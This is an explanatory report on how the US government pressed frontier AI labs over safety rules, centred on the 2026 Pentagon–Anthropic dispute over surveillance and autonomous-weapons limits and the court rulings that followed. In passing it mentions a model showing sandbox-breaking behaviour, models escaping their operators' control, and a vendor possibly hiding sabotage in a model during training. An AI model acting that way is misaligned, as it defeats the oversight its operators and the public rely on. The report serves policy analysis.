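# Government Pressure and Great-Power Rivalry in Setting Safety Rules for Frontier AI Labs

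## Who sets safety rules for frontier AI, and how governments can press on them

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They write many of their own safety rules, covering what customers may do with a model, what tests it must pass before release and when to hold it back. Governments buy these models and want them to do what soldiers and officials ask. They are also responsible for public safety, and worry that the same models will help someone break into a power grid or build a weapon. Since 2025 the United States government has pressed the labs over both concerns, with its officials most often citing competition with China as the reason.

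When a lab and a government disagree about what a model may do, the lab decides by default, because it holds the model and can refuse a customer or delay a release without asking anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Some people who have worked inside the labs think companies should not hold this power. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the news agency AFP that it was "insane" for profit-making companies to be building the technology and that only political action would slow them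 down (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026).

### The rules a lab writes

A usage policy is a lab's terms for its customers, listing what they may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bans using its models to develop weapons or the software that aims and fires them, or to track a person's movements without consent. Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn a customer, slow its access or cut it off. The company rewrites the terms when it sees fit. The revision that took effect on 12 November 2026 spelled out that the weapons ban covers guidance software and the arming of drones, and dropped a blanket ban on personalised campaign messages to voters, as reported in Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt the restrictions to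 a government customer's mission and legal powers, but only if it judges that the remaining restrictions and protections are adequate, so an agency that wants different terms has to persuade the company.

In a safety framework, a lab ties dangerous capabilities to the tests and protections it must have in place before going further. The framework binds the lab, not its customers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate protections before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and the protections must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that, with the right tools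 and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Company insiders make all of these judgements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which protections a model needs, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company also writes the thresholds and can rewrite them. It was doing so in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that dated largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI described the rewrite as part of a general tightening. These documents change quickly. Anthropic's (2026) version history for its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy,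 lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026.

A safeguard is a technical measure that stops a model from helping with a forbidden task. For example, Anthropic sells two products built on the same underlying model. It sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access and pass a check, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has classifiers, smaller programs that screen requests. When a classifier catches a request to write an attack on a computer system, or almost any request for biology research, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic can adjust how much the classifiers block. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug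 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before.

The difference between contract terms and technical filters matters once a government gets involved. An agency could negotiate away every restriction in a usage policy and still have its requests refused because the filter is still on. If a government is worried about misuse, the terms may forbid everything it fears while a clever user still gets past the filter. Anthropic also distinguishes the two, telling customers that a blocked request does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

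### The means a government has

Governments have five main ways to get such rules changed. This section describes the law behind each one in the United States, where most of the disputes have arisen.

The first is purchasing power. An agency can set the terms of its own contracts under ordinary procurement law, but to exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk on national security grounds, it needs a specific statute and must make the findings that statute requires. The supplier can protest or sue, but its other customers and the public generally cannot. In June 2026 the Trump administration gave agencies a general instruction on using this power, in a national security memorandum described in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Agencies must ensure, by contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an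 AI system on which government missions depend.

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign persons. A company can appeal within the department, but Congress exempted these decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company can go to court mainly on constitutional grounds or by claiming that officials exceeded the statute. A week after the memorandum, the department used this power to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by turning off both models for every customer.

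Statutes need a legislature's vote, which in the United States can come from Congress or a state legislature. A company bound by a statute can ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional, and the federal government can sue a state on the ground of preemption, arguing that federal law displaces the state's law on the same subject. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on frameworks the labs had already written. The labs then had to comply with these laws, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document to show how its practices line up with the California and EU requirements.

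A voluntary agreement needs no legal authority because no court or agency can enforce it as law. For the same reason, a company has nothing to appeal, and it can decline to sign or withdraw later if it dislikes the terms. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal oversight of frontier models. Hendrix reports that some observers welcomed the order as a step in the right direction, while Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, writing in Just Security, criticized the administration for declining to make it binding.

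Officials can also press companies informally, through requests, threats or publicity, without a legal order. They need no authority to ask, but the Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress views they disfavour. A company can sue on that ground if it can prove the threat and is willing to fight a government that may also be its customer or regulator. Informal pressure often comes before formal action. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its usage policy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The Pentagon blacklisted the company when it kept two limits on military use.

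A forceful government measure can be hard for its target to contest. An export-control order can take effect within hours and close a product worldwide, and the courts have little say. Statutes bind everyone, but they take months or years to pass, and any company they cover can challenge them in court.

### The race argument

The race argument is that safety rules must stay light because a rival country, usually China, would otherwise take the lead. Its weak form is a complaint that rules are expensive. The strong form, outlined below, deserves more attention.

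A safety rule binds only the labs within reach of the government that makes it. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, the dangerous model is still built, perhaps a few months later, and the rule mainly changes who has it first. Whoever has it first can use it for cyberattacks and military planning before others have built defences, and can sell it abroad and so influence the standards that other countries adopt. A country that is a year ahead can also use some of that year for testing, while a country that is level or behind will feel that it has no time to. On this view, safety requires a lead, so a government that regulates away its lead also loses safety.

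The standard reply to the race argument is that some dangers do not depend on who leads. If a model can walk an amateur through making a pathogen, or if it escapes its operators' control, the harm crosses borders whichever country trained it. A lead protects people from these dangers only if the leader uses it to take more care, and the race argument gives the leader a constant reason not to. The rival can also reason the same way, and then both sides go faster than either would have chosen. OpenAI made a related point in a post covered in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The company argued that global standards would help solve collective action problems, in which everyone acting separately does worse than they would under an agreement.

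Much of the disagreement depends on which danger people have in mind. Who is ahead matters a great deal for military advantage, but an engineered epidemic would be dangerous whoever is ahead. The disagreement also depends on how much of a lead a given rule would use up. A week of testing uses up very little, while a year's pause might use up all of it, so the argument about losing the lead can be sound against one rule and not another. Whether the other side would match a restraint it could verify also matters, and neither argument can settle that without evidence about China and the United States.

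Companies reason about each other in much the same way. The Indian Express reported that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework so that it would no longer stop developing a model it had classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

### How safety became a political subject

In 2023 the American and British governments treated safety as a central task of AI policy. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. It included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect red-teaming results from the developers of the most powerful models. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. On 1 November Britain opened the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration had 28 signatories, including China, and concentrated on safety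 and fair access, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own safety frameworks.

President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, within days of taking office. In his replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", he cast the earlier policy as an obstacle to American leadership. Hendrix points out that the rescission also ended the red-team reporting scheme, which was designed to reveal the kind of risk that alarmed the same administration in 2026.

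The change extended to diplomacy a few weeks later, at the Paris summit in February 2025, which the French hosts had named for "action" rather than safety. Vice President JD Vance tried to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity, and the United States did not sign the closing declaration. In July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a strategy for winning what it called the AI race through innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Safety had a narrower place in the plan, which assigned the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that had been the AI Safety Institute until that June.

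Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made the fullest case against the older approach at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that a policy built around speculative risks holds back competition, entrenches large companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought had failed to fulfil its promise for decades because of fear. He also warned that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. His argument differs from the race argument because it would apply even if China had no AI industry, but both support the same policy.

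Kratsios accepted that the public will not trust AI without some regulation, and he wanted it to be national and specific to each sector. During the same trip, the White House announced that CAISI would help industry develop standards for AI agents (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). This time the United States also signed the closing declaration, alongside more than 80 countries, including China and Russia. MeriTalk observed that the text's preference for voluntary, industry-led measures matched the administration's own position. The United States gave up little by signing, because the declaration does not bind American labs or agencies.

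Four months later the same administration ordered a lab to cut off foreign users. Alondra Nelson, who worked on science policy in the Biden White House, had already argued in the journal *Science* that this administration's approach was "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement", with the government regulating through trade restrictions, industrial policy and immigration controls as well as ordinary rulemaking. Hendrix accepts that description but finds it hard to see a coherent strategy in these policies.

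If Nelson is right, a government's general statements about regulation are a poor guide to how it treats a particular lab, so each dispute has to be examined separately. Each one raises five questions. Who applied the pressure, such as a president, a single department, a foreign regulator or a rival company with influence over officials? Did they want the rule looser or tighter? How did they press, and did any law back them? Did the written policy change, or the filter in the model, or only the public statements? Who could appeal, to which court or agency, and could they do so in time to affect the outcome?

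## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over two limits on military use

By the start of 2026 the American military could use Anthropic's Claude models for several things that the company forbids its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon demanded that it drop both. When the company refused, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred it from government work. Most of the public record comes from the lawsuits Anthropic then filed, which brought both sides' emails and memos into evidence. The fullest account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

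### Claude's entry into classified work

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that supplies the military with data-analysis software, according to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a family of models that Anthropic built for national security users and that can, for example, analyse Top Secret documents. Claude Gov had its own version of the usage policy, which by January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some kinds of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the beginning.

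The Pentagon did not object to the limits at first. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work with both limits in force, after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

The text of those contracts came out a year later, when The Intercept won the release of more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to its report *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to refine their models for areas that included "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the limits the labs say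 they have set. The term "autonomous systems" covers much more than weapons that pick their own targets, so it does not contradict Anthropic's limit, but Anthropic had agreed to work more closely on military autonomy than its public statements suggested.

Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce either limit. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or what the Pentagon asks the model to do. If an officer had used Claude to spy on Americans, it would have breached a contract, but Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else.

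### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to accept that the department, its contractors and subcontractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two in dispute. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued by email and exchanged drafts of contract language.

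Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. He argued that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

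Anthropic's two limits were narrower than the dispute suggested. One covered fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defined as those that take humans out of the loop and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He supported partially autonomous weapons of the kind Ukraine uses. The other limit covered mass surveillance inside the United States, but not lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Claude could therefore propose targets to a human officer or sift intercepted foreign messages without breaching either limit.

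The two sides stayed polite in private, but their public statements grew sharper. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The same month he published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. In February, Michael complained to reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things".

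Meanwhile the Pentagon was finding other suppliers. On 9 February OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company had deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept the deployment, because the Pentagon was also asking OpenAI to allow all lawful uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such worries and "would never hold any veto power". Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production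 Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's argument starts from the chain of command. Voters elect a president, who appoints a secretary of defense, and orders pass from them to commanders who are accountable under military law. A software company is outside that chain. If its contract forbids a use, somebody must decide in doubtful cases whether the ban applies, and a company that helps decide is taking part in the operation. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. In combat there may be no time to call, and the person who answers may know nothing about the mission.

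Michael also argued that Claude could fail the military at a bad moment. In a four-page memo of 2 March, he wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour in the middle of a battle, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government's lawyers cited Claude's refusal of some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when talking to a software contractor. The Pentagon said it intended neither of the two forbidden uses, according to The Washington Times (2026).

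The sabotage claim is the weaker part of this case. Anthropic gave evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot alter it or shut it down, and the government did not rebut this. Anthropic can only supply a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. To sabotage the military, it would have to hide the bad behaviour in a model during training, and a suspicious buyer could suspect any lab of that. The health agency's staff had been using the standard commercial version of Claude, with its usual filters, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the blacklisting, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about.

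The argument about the chain of command is harder to answer, and some of the Pentagon's critics share the worry behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026) that corporations were gaining power over decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". She included both targeting advice and the limits on a state's military use of AI.

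Anthropic defended the two limits on different grounds, basing the weapons limit on reliability. Language models sometimes do things their makers did not intend, especially when they act without supervision, and in a weapon such errors can kill civilians or nearby soldiers. Amodei acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but said today's models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, and said it had not accepted. By this reasoning, the limit should end once the models pass good enough tests.

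More reliable models would not end the surveillance limit, since they make mass surveillance easier. Amodei complained that the law lags behind the technology. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and putting millions of them together used to take more analysts than any agency had. A model can do it automatically for a whole population. Anthropic also worried that Claude might gather more about Americans than an analyst had asked for, so the analyst could break the law by accident.

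One objection is that Congress should change the law if it is out of date, and that a company filling the gap with contract terms is making policy nobody voted for. Amodei's position was that a seller may decline to sell a particular use, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Whether such a refusal amounts to a veto depends on the alternatives, and in February 2026 the Pentagon had few on its classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". Anthropic's refusal therefore constrained the Pentagon for a while. But by September, Michael said, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, so Anthropic had some bargaining power but not a lasting veto.

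### Essential and dangerous at once

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry towards national defence, for instance by making companies fill military orders first. The government uses that act to obtain things it needs, whereas the supply chain risk law that Hegseth had in mind, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is meant to keep threats out of national security systems. It defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage" such a system or otherwise subvert it. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the likely culprits as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

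Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. Hegseth could have replied that the threats were alternatives, and that a product can be risky because the military depends on it. That reply works if the risk is that the supplier will withdraw, but not if the risk is sabotage, which the statute describes. A buyer who suspects a supplier of tampering with its product gains nothing by forcing it to deliver more.

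At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on his social network an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. Agencies that relied on it heavily, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, though neither his post nor Trump's cited a statute. On those terms, a company that used Claude for a customer-service chatbot could not have sold anything to the military.

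Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use Claude. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic to ask what the posts meant for them.

The legal documents came later and covered less. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated the day before. One cited § 3252, the Pentagon's own power over its national security systems, and the other 41 U.S.C. § 4713, a procurement statute for the whole government. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the designation as covering only customers who use Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. Michael was still negotiating, and on the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach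 a deal, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a California court struck down the one under § 3252, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the one under § 4713, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Claude in military operations

Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites Al Jazeera's report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

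Hegseth's post announcing the ban allowed Anthropic's services to continue for up to six months, so the military had his permission to use Claude in the Iranian case, although The Intercept presents that use as happening despite the ban. Hegseth had just called the product a danger to national security. Based on these reports, the military breached neither of Anthropic's limits, which allow a model to suggest targets as long as a person decides. On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When asked whether Claude had played a part, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know. A company that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot tell whether the military is keeping to the terms, and it has to learn about mistakes from news reports.

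### What "lawful" would rule out

The Pentagon said that the law already prevents abuse. The law does prohibit commanders from deliberately attacking civilians with any tool, for example, and agencies from wiretapping Americans without the court orders that surveillance statutes require. The question is whether it also prohibits the two uses Anthropic had singled out.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. According to the department's summary, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that weapons perform reliably under realistic conditions. It does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities policy,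 told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept the ambiguous term "appropriate" from the 2012 version.

A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself could therefore be lawful if officials decided that its designers and commanders had exercised enough judgment beforehand. The testing requirement might keep today's language models out of such weapons, for the same reason Anthropic gave, if the Pentagon applied it strictly. But the directive is department policy, not statute, so the secretary can rewrite it. On the face of Hegseth's January memo, a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement could also waive parts of the directive. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the Pentagon use the models in whatever ways its own policy permits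 at the time.

The law leaves even more open on surveillance, so the word "lawful" excluded much less there than Anthropic wanted. Amodei's example, the purchase of data, is legal now, though he noted that it has drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. "Mass domestic surveillance" has no single legal definition, so an official could truthfully say that the department does not conduct it while analysts feed purchased location records into a model.

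### The terms other labs accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the same day as the two posts. The next day it published extracts and defended them in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow rely on existing law and policy.

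The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment but lets officials decide what is appropriate, so the clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. OpenAI anticipated the concern that later changes in law or policy could loosen the clause, saying that the contract refers to both as they stand today. In the published text, the sentence on human control gives no date, although the sentence on testing cites the directive by date.

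OpenAI put more weight on technical control. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own filters on them and update those filters as it saw fit, and place engineers with security clearances alongside the users. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board the device. Keeping the models in the cloud makes such a weapon harder to build but not impossible, because a drone with a data link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI also criticised rivals that had reduced their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied on usage policies. The court record supports that criticism in Anthropic's case, since its monitor on Claude Gov could not stop anything. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater".

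OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their surveillance clause within three days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing authorities, which left room for constrained monitoring. On 2 March they added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". They specified that the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data, the practice Amodei had described. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

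On paper this is a stronger limit than "all lawful uses" alone, and it closed part of the gap that Anthropic had complained about. Critics objected to the word "intentionally". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that it was "the get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, an under secretary of the Army in the Obama administration, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, because that would keep OpenAI's tools out of intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Outsiders could not confirm whether the contract contains the exclusion because OpenAI has not published the full text.

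The released documents added to the doubt. One version of the contract described "OpenAI Mission Models" that would have "minimal refusal rates", meaning models trained or filtered to turn down as few military requests as possible. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed contract, then within hours told reporters to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the text was a Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. Even if they are right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from the model as well as fewer restrictions in the contract.

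On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for its classified systems: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Senator Elizabeth Warren protested in July that the department had released virtually no details of the contracts (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The Intercept found nothing like it in the papers released so far for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks, which may contain similar terms. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the terms the eight companies accepted with those Anthropic refused.

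Lab employees objected, but this did not change the terms of any contract. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies signed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit, arguing that punishing the company would chill professional debate among those who best understand how the technology could cause a catastrophe. Demonstrators displayed mock killer robots outside the Capitol on 6 March to protest OpenAI's contract. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not carry the supply chain label and asked it to offer every lab the same terms, but OpenAI had already signed, which made Anthropic easier to replace. Trade associations for government contractors also filed a brief, saying their members feared the same treatment without any prior findings or process.

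### The rule against vendor control

On 5 June, Trump responded to the dispute with Anthropic by issuing a rule that covers all AI vendors. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that no vendor or adversary can shut off an AI system they rely on. It also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The reasoning would be familiar to any military buyer. An intruder who breaks into a supplier could use the supplier's off switch to disable a system in wartime, and even an honest supplier may close, change owners or change its mind.

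The clause concerns what a vendor is able to do, so it is an odd fit for the Anthropic case. Anthropic could not disable Claude Gov, and its two limits were promises by the customer. OpenAI advertised a system in which it runs the model, updates the filters and can block a forbidden request, which is much closer to the capability Trump described. Read strictly, the memorandum restricts a lab with working technical safeguards more than it restricts one with a list of forbidden uses.

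The memorandum's wording on government approval applies most naturally to modifying a system, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) extends it to disabling and degrading one. On that wider reading, a lab could keep its filters if the Pentagon had agreed to them in advance, and the Pentagon would then decide which safeguards remain.

Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to write the policy into their contract requirements. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. *White House Publishes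 National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, called the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

In the same document, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The revision was still pending that summer, when Just Security, a legal journal, urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten definitions, because the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. If the new directive requires less human judgment, any vendor that has agreed to all lawful uses, without specifying a date or a limit of its own, will have agreed to that as well.

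## What the courts decided about blacklisting Anthropic

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and six days later the company sued in two courts. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) says the company had to use both. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and an appeals court generally cannot hear other kinds of claim first. Anthropic therefore went to a trial court in California to challenge the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the posts in which Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban.

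### The two statutes

Congress enacted what is now § 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalised computer industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, but only to guard against sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Before acting, the secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which milder measures the department considered. The statute gives the supplier no right to advance notice or a chance to reply. Lawfare, a legal journal, pointed out that the government can prevent judicial review by limiting disclosure of its decision, though in this case it filed the whole record publicly.

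The other power, § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and lets any executive agency exclude a supplier, including a subcontractor. Its definition of the risk covers anyone who might sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it, and does not mention an adversary. The supplier normally gets 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth cited urgency and made the exclusion immediate. A supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. When Hegseth acted, no court had interpreted either statute, and Lawfare knew of no American company that the government had ever designated under them.

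### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction temporarily blocking Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation. She wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026). On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of the case, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

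Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation has to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Emil Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

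The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years, had praised Claude and had cleared the company for secret work. Nobody there mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, a risk that signing the contract would not have removed.

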